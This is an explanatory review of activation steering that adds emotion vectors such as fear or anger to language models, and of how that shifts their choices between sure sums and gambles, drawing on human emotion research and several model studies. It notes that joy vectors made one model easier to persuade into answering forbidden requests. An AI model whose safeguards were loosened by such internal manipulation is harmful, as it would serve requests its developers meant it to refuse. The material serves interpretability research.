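# Steering language models toward emotions, and what it does to their choices under risk

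## Risky choice, expected value and what emotions do to people

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector, which is a long list of numbers, to the model's internal activations as it runs. The model's weights stay the same. Researchers can estimate an emotion vector, which represents an emotion such as fear or anger inside the model, from texts that express or evoke that emotion. Several groups have added emotion vectors to language models and then given the steered models lotteries, bargaining games and other decisions with uncertain outcomes. Steering may make a model more or less willing to take risks while it still prefers good gambles to bad ones, or it may make the model stop responding to what the gambles are worth. Much of the research depends on distinguishing these two effects. The evidence concerns behaviour and internal representations, and it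 does not settle whether models feel anything.

### A sure sum or a gamble

Take a choice between $50 for certain and a 40% chance of $138, where losing the gamble pays nothing. The expected value (EV) of an option is the sum of each payoff times its probability. For the gamble this gives

0.4 × $138 + 0.6 × $0 = $55.20.

The EV gap is the expected value of the gamble minus the sure amount, here $55.20 − $50 = +$5.20. If the prize drops to $112, the expected value falls to $44.80 and the EV gap becomes −$5.20. Over a year of daily choices, always gambling would earn on average about $1,900 more than always taking the $50 at the original prize, and about $1,900 less at the $112 prize.

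Expected value does not determine what a person should do in a single choice like this. A tenant who is $50 short on the rent has good reason to take the money, and economists have several standard explanations for why people turn down gambles with a positive EV gap (diminishing value of extra money, distorted weighting of probabilities, a special dislike of losses). A single refusal therefore reveals little, so it is more informative to offer the same person many gambles, some better and some worse, and see whether their answers follow the EV gap.

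A choice curve puts those answers in one picture. It plots the probability of taking the gamble against the EV gap, and a common form for it is the logistic function:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t × EV gap + b)))

The slope t measures EV sensitivity, or how strongly the probability of gambling rises with the EV gap. Each extra dollar of EV gap multiplies the odds of gambling by about 2.7 when t is 1, but by only about 1.1 when t is 0.1. The intercept b measures the general tendency to gamble or avoid gambling. At an EV gap of zero, the chance of gambling is 50% if b is 0, lower if b is negative and higher if b is positive. The curve crosses 50% where the EV gap equals −b/t, so with t = 1 and b = −3, the gamble must be worth $3 more than the sure sum before the two options are equally likely to be chosen.

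### Shift, lost slope and saturation

An emotion or a steering vector could change this curve in different ways. The table uses invented parameters to illustrate how each change affects the two gambles above.

| Curve | t | b | $138 prize (EV gap +$5.20) | $112 prize (EV gap −$5.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0 | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Shift | 1 | −3 | 90% | almost 0% |
| Lost slope | 0.1 | 0 | 63% | 37% |
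| Saturation | 1 | −12 | 0.1% | almost 0% |

The shifted chooser is more cautious but still distinguishes between the two gambles. It turns down the better gamble one time in ten because it wants a $3 margin. Most people would recognise this as ordinary risk aversion.

With the slope gone, the chooser takes the bad gamble more than a third of the time and passes up the good one more than a third of the time. It has not become more cautious, since its average rate of gambling across the two is 50%, the same as at the starting point. An experimenter who reported only that average would conclude that nothing had happened. The shift lowers the average to 45%, so it looks like the bigger effect even though it does much less damage to the quality of the choices.

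Saturation means the chooser gives the same answer on every trial, so the curve is flat at 0 or at 1. In the last row of the table the slope is still 1, but the intercept has moved so far that both gambles lie well below the point where the chooser accepts half the time. That point is an EV gap of $12, or a prize of $155. When offered a 40% chance of $170, the same chooser gambles 99.8% of the time.

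A chooser with t = 0 and b = −7, by contrast, ignores the EV gap and refuses 99.9% of all gambles. On prizes between $112 and $138, nobody could tell it from the previous chooser, which is still sensitive to value, in a realistic number of trials. Only a wider range of prizes separates them, because over a narrow range a large shift of the curve produces the same flat line as a loss of slope. Fitting the logistic formula to the data does not help, because when every answer is a refusal, many pairs of t and b fit about equally well. An experimenter who finds a flat line has to raise the prizes until the curve turns upward or reduce the steering strength, the number by which researchers multiply the vector before adding it.

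### Fear and anger in people

An emotion vector is unrelated to the lottery in the model's prompt, so its nearest human counterpart is an incidental emotion, one whose cause has nothing to do with the decision. An example is the irritation left over from a traffic jam when a person chooses a pension fund. *Relief from incidental fear evokes exuberant risk taking* (van Well, O'Doherty and van Winden, 2019) describes such emotions as not normatively relevant to the choice. The $138 gamble, for example, pays the same whether the person is frightened or calm.

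Psychologists have nevertheless claimed that such feelings matter a good deal, and researchers who experiment on models borrow their predictions from that work. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026), for instance, steers a model that rates earthquake damage to buildings, and starts from the finding that fear makes people averse to risk. The classic source is *Fear, anger, and risk* (Lerner and Keltner, 2001), which reports four studies. In the first, 75 students filled in questionnaires about how fearful and how angry they generally were, then answered Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's well-known problem about a disease outbreak. The problem compares two programmes. One saves 200 of 600 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. The students also saw the problem worded in terms of deaths instead of lives saved. Fearful students leaned toward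 the certain programme and angry students toward the gamble, whichever wording they read.

In the next two studies, with 601 and 118 participants, Lerner and Keltner measured perceived risk by asking people to estimate their own chances of events such as a heart attack or marriage to someone wealthy. Fearful people gave pessimistic estimates, while angry people gave optimistic ones that were closer to happy people's estimates than to fearful people's. In the fourth study, they induced specific emotions instead of measuring people's dispositions, and fear and anger again had opposite effects.

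Theories that sort emotions by whether they are pleasant did not predict this, because fear and anger are both unpleasant and so should both make people pessimistic about risk. Lerner and Keltner's appraisal-tendency framework instead distinguishes emotions by the judgements that accompany them. A frightened person feels uncertain about what will happen and unable to control it, whereas an angry person feels sure about what happened and able to act on it. In *Feelings and Consumer Decision Making*, Han, Lerner and Keltner describe how a specific emotion carries over from a past situation and affects later judgements. A frightened investor sees an unclear prospect as out of control, while an angry one sees the same prospect as manageable.

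The framework also makes predictions about emotions other than fear and anger. Happiness goes with certainty and control, so its effects should resemble those of anger, while hope is pleasant but uncertain, so its effects should resemble those of fear. Effects should also be largest for ambiguous events, which leave the most room for interpretation. A lottery with a 40% chance of $138 leaves a person nothing to interpret or control, so the framework gives less reason to expect an effect there than in a judgement about one's own future health.

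Support for this mechanism comes mainly from studies of perceived risk. In Lerner and Keltner's data, appraisals of control mediated the effect of the emotions. *Focusing on appraisals*, a set of four studies about driving, tested the mechanism more directly. It first found that anger lowered perceived risk on the road and fear raised it. It then had people reconsider the situation with respect to certainty, control or responsibility, after which the difference between the emotions shrank or disappeared. Lerner, Gonzalez, Small and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, found the same pattern in a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans after the September 11th attacks. Fear raised estimates of risk and plans for precautions, and anger lowered them.

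Actual gambling is a different outcome, and there is less evidence on it. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) cites an experiment by Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez in which induced anger led to more risk-taking on a gambling task than induced fear did. Comparing anger with fear cannot show whether anger increased gambling, fear reduced it, or both. Work by the same three researchers is also cited as evidence of the opposite pattern, with fear increasing risk-taking. The likely reason is that the effect depends on whether the risk comes from a lottery or from another player's decision.

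### Average effects across studies

Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020), in *The influence of fear on risk taking*, pooled 136 effect sizes from 68 independent samples, with 9,544 participants. Some studies induced fear, while others measured how fearful or anxious people already were. Some measured choices and others measured estimates of risk. As Lerner and Keltner had predicted, more fear went with fewer risky choices and higher estimates of risk. The average correlation was r = 0.22, so fear accounted for about 5% of the variation (r²).

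The breakdown by type of study is more useful for comparing people with models. The mean effect was 0.14 for simple gambles, the closest match to the lotteries given to steered models, and 0.15 for experiments that induced fear. It was 0.33 for studies of clinically anxious people and 0.37 for a task in which participants pump up a virtual balloon without knowing when it will burst. In most of these categories the standard deviation was at least as large as the mean (0.24 for simple gambles), and Wake and colleagues could not explain much of this variation. Many individual studies must therefore have found no effect or the opposite one.

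One result in the same table doesn't fit the appraisal account well. If anger pushes people toward risk and fear pushes them away from it, frightened people should differ more from angry people than from people in a neutral state. But the raw mean effect size was smaller with angry controls (0.13) than with neutral ones (0.25). These averages don't control for the many differences between studies, and only 15 effect sizes used angry controls, so they don't refute the account, though they don't support it either.

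A later meta-analysis, Marini's (2023) *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab*, covered only incidental emotions and financial risk. Researchers by then accepted that results in the field disagreed widely. Marini coded 114 effect sizes from 26 articles on happiness, sadness, fear and anger, together with features of each study's design and sample, to explain why.

### Weak and null results

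The original study has had one close replication. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated the first three of Lerner and Keltner's studies with 780 American online workers, using a design and analysis they had fixed in advance. They wanted to recheck the findings because some of the 2001 results rested on one-tailed tests with p-values of 0.055 and 0.08, and one of the studies had compared only people with extreme scores.

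The findings on optimism held up. Fearful people were less optimistic about their futures, and angry and happy people were more optimistic. For unpleasant events alone, though, angry people were more pessimistic, as the older theory about pleasant and unpleasant emotions would predict.

The findings on choice held up only in part. In a regression that included fear, anger and happiness together, the coefficient for anger was 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.62), so angrier people did prefer the gamble more. The coefficient for fear was −0.08 (−0.23 to 0.08). The simple correlations in Lu and colleagues' manuscript were 0.10 for anger and −0.03 for fear, both smaller in size than 0.12, which the team had set before collecting data as the smallest correlation of interest. The replication left out the fourth study, which induced emotions, so it did not test whether brief fear changes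 people's choices.

Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2025), in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, tested that with real money. They showed each of 186 students in Nottingham one of three videos: a documentary about the Great Barrier Reef (the control), a frightening scene from *The Shining*, or news footage of the BSE crisis, the British food scare over infected beef. Each student then made 25 choices between a 50% chance of £12 and a sure amount that rose down the list. The sure amount at which a student switches from the lottery to the money is worth as much to that student as the lottery. Finding this amount is another way of finding the point where the choice curve crosses 50%.

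The horror clip raised reported fear by about 2.2 points on a scale from 0 to 8 and left the other negative emotions nearly unchanged. But it lowered the average value students placed on the lottery by only 16 pence, a difference well within chance (p = 0.532). The BSE footage, which produced a mixture of fear, disgust and other unpleasant feelings, lowered it by 48 pence (p = 0.074). Effects were stronger when the students did not know the odds, as the appraisal account predicts.

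Masters and colleagues then separated men from women and found effects only among the men, who valued the risky lottery 91 pence lower after the BSE footage. Self-reported fear did not explain the change. In the group that saw the horror clip, men who reported more fear did not value the lottery less. A loss of calm, pleasant feelings did predict lower valuations. With 167 usable valuations split over three groups and two sexes, these results are suggestive at best, and Masters and colleagues call the analysis of individual emotions exploratory. Still, if a clip raises fear and lowers risk-taking, that alone does not establish that fear caused the drop.

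The largest experiment found no significant effect of emotion on risk-taking. In *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking*, Dong, Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2026) recruited 7,000 people online, followed a detailed plan written beforehand, and paid participants according to their choices. Film clips induced one of five states: calm, happiness, fear and anxiety, sadness, or a mixture of sadness, anger and disgust. A control group did the risk task without watching a clip. The clips had large effects on the emotions they targeted, but risk-taking did not differ significantly between the positive and negative conditions, or between the emotion conditions and the control group.

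### How firm the human yardstick is

The null result from 7,000 people is hard to reconcile with the average effect of 0.15 across the experimental studies in Wake and colleagues' meta-analysis. Real money does not explain the difference, since the studies with tangible rewards showed larger effects than the rest (0.30 against 0.16). The use of film clips might explain it, since the six effect sizes from video inductions averaged only 0.08, while still images averaged 0.33. But if the clips were a weak way to induce emotion, reported emotion should have changed only weakly, and both Masters and colleagues and Dong and colleagues measured strong changes. Small experiments are also more likely to be published when their results are striking, so a meta-analysis of published work over-represents them. For the specific claim that a passing fear makes people gamble less, the large planned experiment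 deserves more weight than the average of many small ones.

The effect of anger is less settled. Dong and colleagues induced anger only in combination with sadness and disgust, and on the appraisal account the sadness could easily have cancelled the effect of the anger. Lu and colleagues found that people with angry dispositions preferred the gamble, but a disposition is not the same as a passing state, and people who are often angry differ from others in many ways besides anger. The prediction that anger should make a steered model gamble more therefore rests on a modest correlation and a few small experiments. Human studies give much better support for the prediction that fear should make a model rate dangers as greater.

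Zhou cites the null experiment and reasonably concludes from it that researchers have to test whether an emotion-based manipulation works in a model instead of assuming it will. Zhou also writes that the steered model matched the human pattern in "sign, magnitude and specificity". The claim about sign is fair for perceived danger, but a match in magnitude is hard to interpret because the human effect ranges from none to moderate depending on the task, the sample and how fear is induced.

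The human studies also provide little evidence about the slope of the choice curve. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, both programmes save 200 people on average, so the EV gap is zero and the answers can only show a general leaning toward or away from risk. The price list that Masters and colleagues used locates the point of indifference but does not measure how sharply choices change around it. However, they excluded 19 of the 186 valuations because the students had switched back and forth between the lottery and the money, as a person with a shallow curve would tend to do. This switching was unrelated to which video a student had watched, which is crude evidence that frightened people still respond to what a gamble is worth.

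## How an emotion vector is made and added to a model

### Adding a vector to the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of several thousand numbers for each one, called its hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta). Each layer computes adjustments from the hidden states and adds them to the numbers already there. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the latest token's hidden state to score every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

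Steering adds one more term to that sum. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the operation as

h ← h + αv

Here h is a hidden state at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. For example, if a hidden state had three numbers instead of several thousand, adding a fear vector of (0.6, 0, −0.8) at strength 5 to a hidden state of (2, −1, 3) would give (5, −1, −1). The later layers then process the changed hidden state as if the earlier layers had produced it. The experimenter also chooses the layers and tokens at which to add the vector. Several of the emotion studies add it at every token, so it affects both how the model processes the question and how it writes the answer.

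The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a concept as a direction in the space of its hidden states, so that moving a hidden state along that direction strengthens the concept. If this holds, the simplest way to find the direction is to average the hidden states over texts that show the concept and subtract the average over texts that do not. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) distinguishes two common ways to record the hidden states, either at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, or as an average over the response. Methods for making emotion vectors differ in how they record hidden states, and even more in which texts they compare.

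### Emotional texts against neutral ones

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) tests many ways of making emotion vectors. One of the best uses GoEmotions, a collection of user-written texts that people have labelled with fine-grained emotions. The researchers run each text through the model and average the hidden states over all its tokens. They then train a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the numbers in the averaged hidden state to predict whether the text expresses, say, anger. The weights form a vector, which they scale to length 1, so the strength equals the size of the change to the hidden state.

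Subtracting the averages instead of training a probe made almost no difference, but the choice of layers mattered far more. Adding a GoEmotions vector at layers 16 and 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, with a strength of 5, produced text that GPT-4o rated 4.3 out of 5 for fluency. Adding one at all 32 layers, with a strength of only 0.55, lowered the rating to 1.6.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) use the same method for the lottery experiments in *Sparks of Rationality*, with separate contrasts such as fear against neutral and anger against neutral. They add the vectors at layers 25 and 26 of two Qwen3 models from Alibaba, and at layers 18 and 19 of Olmo-3-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. Using neutral writing as the contrast can make emotions harder to compare, because frightened and angry writing differ from it in some of the same ways, such as being intense. The two vectors therefore probably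 share a component that isn't specific to either emotion.

### One emotion against the others

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* by comparing each emotion with five others. Their texts come from crowd-enVENT, a corpus in which members of the public describe events that made them feel an emotion. They kept only the descriptions whose emotion annotators largely agreed on, and had GPT-5.2 rewrite them in a uniform style. To check whether style still differed between emotions, they trained a classifier to predict the emotion from grammar alone, such as the proportion of verbs or pronouns. It was right 27% of the time, compared with 17% by chance, so a little stylistic information remained.

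To make a fear vector, the method takes the hidden state at the last token of each description and contrasts those from the fear descriptions with all the others. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, and uses the first component as the fear vector. Lin and colleagues add this vector at every token, in the middle third of the model's layers.

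In the last step of the extraction, Lin and colleagues apply principal component analysis to "mean-centered" vectors, but they do not specify in their method section which mean they subtract. If it is the average of the other emotions, the first component will mostly capture the difference between fear and those emotions. If it is the average of the fear texts, the subtraction removes that difference, and the component shows how the fear texts differ from one another. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the researchers have to decide which direction along it represents fear.

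### Stories about named emotions

The largest extraction comes from Anthropic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, listed 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write one-paragraph stories in which a character experiences each emotion. With 100 topics and 12 stories per topic, this gave 1,200 stories per emotion, or about 205,000 in all. They then made the vectors as follows:

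1. Record the residual stream at each layer while the model reads a story, and average it from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. Average over all the stories for one emotion, and subtract the mean across the different emotions.
3. Run the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, find the main directions in which those hidden states vary (enough to explain half the variance), and remove any part of the emotion vector that lies along them.

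The third step removes variation also found in neutral text, such as differences in topic or format. This reduced noise, but Sofroniew and colleagues got the same qualitative results without it. They used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model for most of their analyses.

Because the stories are about characters, each vector represents the concept of an emotion, regardless of who has it. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at the current point in the text and do not keep a lasting record of any character's state, including the assistant's. Adding a fear vector at every token therefore activates the concept of fear throughout the text. The model may treat this as fear in the assistant, the user or the situation.

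### Steering valence, arousal and dominance

Psychologists often describe emotions by their position on a few scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, arousal runs from calm to excited, and dominance is the sense of being in control. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal. They differ mainly in dominance, which is close to the sense of control in Lerner and Keltner's appraisal account. Anthropic's emotion vectors have some of the same structure, although they weren't built to have it. Sofroniew and colleagues identified the main directions in which these vectors vary. The first correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.81, and another correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66.

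Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, steer along the three scales directly. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a hidden state as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. To find the features for valence, they give Qwen3-8B pairs of prompts with the same task but different emotional labels, take the 50 features whose activity differs most, and keep those that recur across many pairs. They repeat this for arousal and dominance. The autoencoder's decoder then converts a change in those features into a direction in the residual stream at layer 17. They adjust the length of this direction to the size of the current hidden state and add it to that state, with a setting between −10 and 10 for each scale.

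The printed formula contains an error. It includes the setting's sign twice, and the two cancel, so a valence of −3 would push the model in the same direction as +3. The reported results differ between negative and positive settings, so the code presumably uses a different formula.

Sun and colleagues tested an agent with three parts: a planner, a decider that accepts or rejects plans and picks the final answer, and an executor that uses tools. The tasks were research and question-answering problems, and none involved gambles. On all three scales (valence, arousal and dominance), moderate settings worked best and extreme ones worst. Compared with the neutral setting, the overall success rate rose by 28.0% at a dominance of +3, by 16.7% at an arousal of +3 and by 16.0% at a valence of −3. Planning changed a great deal, while the executor changed least of the three parts. Positive dominance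 settings produced on average 79.8% more valid plans than negative ones, and an arousal of +3 made the agent replan 46.0% less often.

Each of these gains is the best result from several settings, so part of it may be due to chance. When Sun and colleagues steered random features instead on a set of logic questions, the variation in performance fell by 70.9%. This is good evidence that the selected features matter for those questions, but it doesn't measure how noisy the agent results are.

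### Emotion prompting

Emotion prompting uses instructions in the prompt instead of changing the hidden states directly. The experimenter tells the model to act as if it felt an emotion, often with a few example texts, and varies the intensity with words such as "slightly" or "highly". Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared prompting with emotion vectors on Llama-3.1-8B. In the table, tone is the share of free-form answers that GPT-4o assigned to the intended emotion, and self-report is how often Llama picked that emotion from a list. The last row uses a vector made from a different set of texts.

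| Method | Tone | Self-report | Fluency (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Prompt with examples, high intensity | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vector at two layers, strength 3 | 50.3% | 85.7% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Vector at two layers, strength 5 | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Vector at all layers, strength 0.8 | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Prompting outperforms steering on nearly every measure, but it offers little control over intensity, because mild and strong wordings produce about the same amount of emotion. Steering strength is a number that the experimenter can raise gradually, and the text becomes more emotional as it increases. This helps when studying choices, because researchers can see where a choice curve starts to shift and where it flattens.

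Prompts also make the results harder to interpret, since a model told to act afraid can choose the safe option because frightened people are expected to. Tak and colleagues found that in the reasoning Qwen3 wrote before answering, the prompted model discussed the emotion it had to portray, while the steered model's reasoning took on a frightened tone. Steering removes the instruction, but a steered model can still read its own frightened sentences and act on them.

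In other comparisons, prompting also produced better text than steering. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered text scored 49.3 for coherence, while prompted text scored about 88. Steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures, which requires knowledge as well as tone.

### Why strengths from different papers are not comparable

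The table below lists the steering strengths that researchers used or recommended. They range from 0.2 to 100, but a larger number does not mean a stronger emotion.

| Study | Model | Layers | Length of vector | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | a few | 1 | about 1–8 |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | all | 1 | about 0.2–0.8 |
| Tak and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 25 and 26 | 1 | 20–40 |
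| Tak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 25 and 26 | 1 | 80–100 |
| Tak and colleagues | Olmo-3-7B | 18 and 19 | 1 | 8–10 |
| Lin and colleagues | several small models | middle third | no normalisation in the formula | 0.6–1.5 |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | middle layers | relative to the residual stream | 0.5 in one test |

One reason is that the effect of a given strength depends on the vector's length. A strength of 1 with a vector of length 40 changes the hidden state as much as a strength of 40 with a vector of length 1. Lin and colleagues' formula multiplies the principal component by the strength without first dividing the component by its length. Standard software returns components of length 1, which would put their strengths on the same scale as Banayeeanzade and colleagues', but Lin and colleagues do not specify the length in their method section.

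The effect of a given strength also depends on the size of the residual stream, which varies between models and layers. If hidden states had a typical length of 60 in one model and 300 in another, adding a unit-length vector at strength 30 would amount to half of the original state in the first model and a tenth in the second. This may be why Tak and colleagues needed much larger strengths on Qwen3-8B than on Qwen3-4B, with the same recipe at the same two layers. Effects also accumulate over layers, so a small strength at every layer can have a larger effect than a large strength at two.

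Sofroniew and colleagues deal with the second problem by expressing strength as a fraction of the average length of the residual stream. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, also adjust the scale for each model. They look for the largest fraction at which the text remains coherent and its emotional tone has detectably changed, and call that a dose of 1. A dose of 0.5 is half that fraction. Without a common scale, readers can compare strengths within one model and recipe but not between papers.

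### Checking that the vector carries an emotion

Adding any large enough vector to a model will change its behavior. To claim that fear changed a choice, an experimenter has to rule out that the vector merely disrupted the model's computation, which takes more than one check.

The most obvious check on an emotion vector is self-report, which means asking the steered model how it feels and seeing whether it names the intended emotion. Lin and colleagues gave models from the Qwen2.5 family seven labels to choose from, in shuffled order, and steered one layer at a time. They counted the layers, out of 88 across the models, at which the intended emotion became the most probable answer. For anger the count was 20 at a strength of 1. For fear it was 0 at every strength up to 10 and never exceeded 7 at strengths of 40 and 80. At the strengths used in their games, this check therefore gives no evidence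 that the fear vector represents fear. The vector may still work in the games, because there they steer a third of the layers at once, which has a greater effect.

A vector could pass a self-report check just by making the word "afraid" more likely, so passing is limited evidence. A vector can also fail the check and still affect tone. With one of Banayeeanzade and colleagues' vectors, 72.7% of free-form answers had the right tone, but the model named the right emotion only 1.7% of the time. Better evidence comes from situations that never mention the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues varied only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol, and the reading along the fear vector changed with the danger. They also measured how each emotion vector's response to descriptions of activities related to the model's preferences among those activities. Across 35 emotions, this relation predicted how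 steering with the vector would change those preferences (r = 0.85).

A second check is to subtract the vector instead of adding it. Both change the hidden state by the same amount, so if they push a choice in opposite directions, the size of the change cannot explain the difference. The check works best when the text stays coherent in both cases, but one direction may harm coherence more than the other. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that coherence broke down at lower strengths, and more abruptly, when researchers amplified a personality trait to extremes than when they steered the model toward neutral behaviour.

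In a random-vector control, the experimenter adds a random vector of the same length as the emotion vector, at the same layers and tokens. Any effect the emotion vector has beyond that of the random vector is due to its direction. This is a fairly lenient comparison. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to everything the model represents, so it may disturb the model less than a meaningful but irrelevant direction would. A second emotion vector of the same length is a stricter control. If fear and anger vectors both make a model refuse every gamble, the refusals are probably not specific to fear.

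Berg and Kaiser combine several of these checks. They built a vector for pleasant against unpleasant states and had each model write about two "zones" with meaningless names, with steering on for one and off for the other. The model then chose a zone with steering off. More positive steering made it more likely to choose the steered zone, and negative steering had the opposite effect. To test whether the model was only reacting to its own cheerful or gloomy sentences, they had it write all the text without steering and applied the vector only while it read the text back, so the words were identical in every condition. The vector still moved choices in proportion to its strength in five of the seven models, while random directions of equal length had much smaller effects, centred near zero.

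The fourth check is text quality. Banayeeanzade and colleagues kept only methods whose text averaged at least 4 out of 5 for fluency, and treated the rest as failures of method. That is a sensible minimum, but a model can write fluently and still lose track of the question. *Steering at the Source* found that declines in fluency and knowledge did not predict the loss of coherence in steered models.

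### How reliable steering vectors are

Early demonstrations reported average effects, which can hide failures on individual inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) showed that a vector's effect varied widely between inputs and that, for several concepts, the vector failed after reasonable changes to the prompt. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared vectors made with seven types of prompt. All seven types produced the intended effect on average, but often produced the opposite effect on individual questions.

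Each pair of contrasting examples gives its own difference between hidden states. The same work found that vectors work better when these differences point in similar directions and when the two groups of examples lie far apart, so both properties can help predict whether a vector will work. A longer study, Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), concludes that vectors are unreliable when a straight line is a poor approximation of how the model represents a behaviour. His tests used 36 sets of two-option questions on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023. The model's age limits how far the results apply to current models, but most lottery experiments also use two-option questions.

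Emotions seem to be among the easier targets for steering. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that emotion vectors changed behaviour in every model tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. As side effects, Qwen models produced stray Chinese tokens and a Gemma model produced emoji. In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026), the emotional tone of three larger models grew stronger with each increase in steering strength, from 5 to 10 to 50, for eight emotions. But measuring tone can miss other effects of steering. In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' tests, joy vectors also made Llama-3.1-8B easier to persuade to answer forbidden requests.

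### What happens when the vector is too strong

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed the effect of steering strength in a simplified model, where each token's score is a weighted sum of the hidden state. As strength grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Only the tokens that the vector favours most keep gaining, until they have all the probability. Steering is useful at intermediate strengths, and the range depends on the prompt. Experiments on eleven real language models supported these predictions.

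Applied to a lottery, the simplified model has a notable consequence. Let w_G and w_S be the weights that produce the scores for "gamble" and "sure sum". After steering, the log-odds of gambling are

(w_G − w_S)·h + α (w_G − w_S)·v

The first term contains everything the model has computed about the prizes and probabilities. The second term is the same for every lottery, so steering shifts the choice curve by changing its intercept but not its slope. If the steering is strong enough, the curve saturates.

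In real models, researchers add the vector halfway through the layers, and the later layers rescale each hidden state to a standard size before using it. A large vector therefore leaves less of the original state. If the added vector is as long as the original state and at right angles to it, the original state shrinks to 71% of its former size after rescaling. If it is three times as long, only 32% is left. The information about prizes and probabilities shrinks too, so strong steering should flatten the choice curve as well as shift it. *Why Steering Works* (2026) gives a related explanation, that strong steering pushes hidden states out of the region the model learned to process during training, but it assumes this without demonstrating it.

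In one example, Tak and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B toward fear at a strength of 100, the top of the range they recommend for that model, and had it choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. The unsteered model produced a long discussion of interest rates and gave indifference as its answer. The steered model's output shifted to which option was worse, repeated the instruction to choose one several times, and included statements that it could not tell what the question was. An experimenter who saw only the final answers from a model in that state could easily misread this confusion as a cautious choice.

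## A sure sum or a gamble: fear and anger in Qwen3, Llama and Olmo

An experimenter needs answers to many lotteries of different value to tell caution from confusion. Tak and colleagues collected such answers from several open models under three conditions: no emotion, fear or anger in the prompt, and an added emotion vector. They then drew a choice curve for each condition.

### The lotteries

Each question offered a sure amount of $10, $20, $50 or $100 against a gamble that paid a prize with probability p and otherwise nothing. There were eight values of p: 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. Tak and colleagues left out 0.50 because a familiar number might attract answers for its own sake. They set the prize so that the gamble was worth 5%, 7.5%, 10%, 12.5% or 15% more or less than the sure amount S. If δ stands for that percentage,

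prize = S × (1 + δ) / p,

which they then rounded. Four sure amounts, eight probabilities and ten values of δ make 320 combinations. The earlier example of $50 against a 40% chance of $138 is one of them, with δ at +10%, and the version with a $112 prize has δ at −10%.

In dollars, the EV gaps depend heavily on the stake. The table gives the smallest and largest gaps before rounding.

| Sure amount | Gamble worth 5% more or less | Gamble worth 15% more or less |
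|---|---|---|
| $10 | ±$0.50 | ±$1.50 |
| $20 | ±$1.00 | ±$3.00 |
| $50 | ±$2.50 | ±$7.50 |
| $100 | ±$5.00 | ±$15.00 |

For each trial, the experimenters drew the wording at random from three templates and shuffled the order of the two options, so that a habit of picking the first option could not be mistaken for caution. In one template, they told the model to choose exactly one option and repeat its text word for word. None of the templates included a goal such as earning as much as possible.

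The models ran with greedy decoding, so they always output the most probable next token and gave the same answer to the same prompt. If a model gambled 70% of the time at some EV gap, it took the gamble in 70% of the different questions with that gap. A gradual curve means that something besides the EV gap, such as the stake, the odds or the wording, also affected the answers.

Tak and colleagues fitted the logistic choice curve described earlier, with a separate slope and intercept for each condition. Their main results come from Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They repeated the task on Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and two versions of Olmo-3-7B, one trained to reason and one trained only to follow instructions.

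The fear prompt told the model to pretend to be a human experiencing fear, and gave it statements about feeling unsafe and expecting the worst. Tak and colleagues take this approach from *EAI* (Mozikov, Severin and colleagues, 2024), which tested how emotions affect language models in strategic games and ethical dilemmas. For the main comparison, they used medium-intensity prompts and vectors at a strength of 35.

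### Choices without an added emotion

With no emotion added, Qwen3-4B took nearly every gamble with an expected value above the sure amount and refused nearly every gamble with one below it. Its choices switched sharply near the point where the two were equal. It was therefore nearly risk-neutral, although nobody had told it to maximise its earnings.

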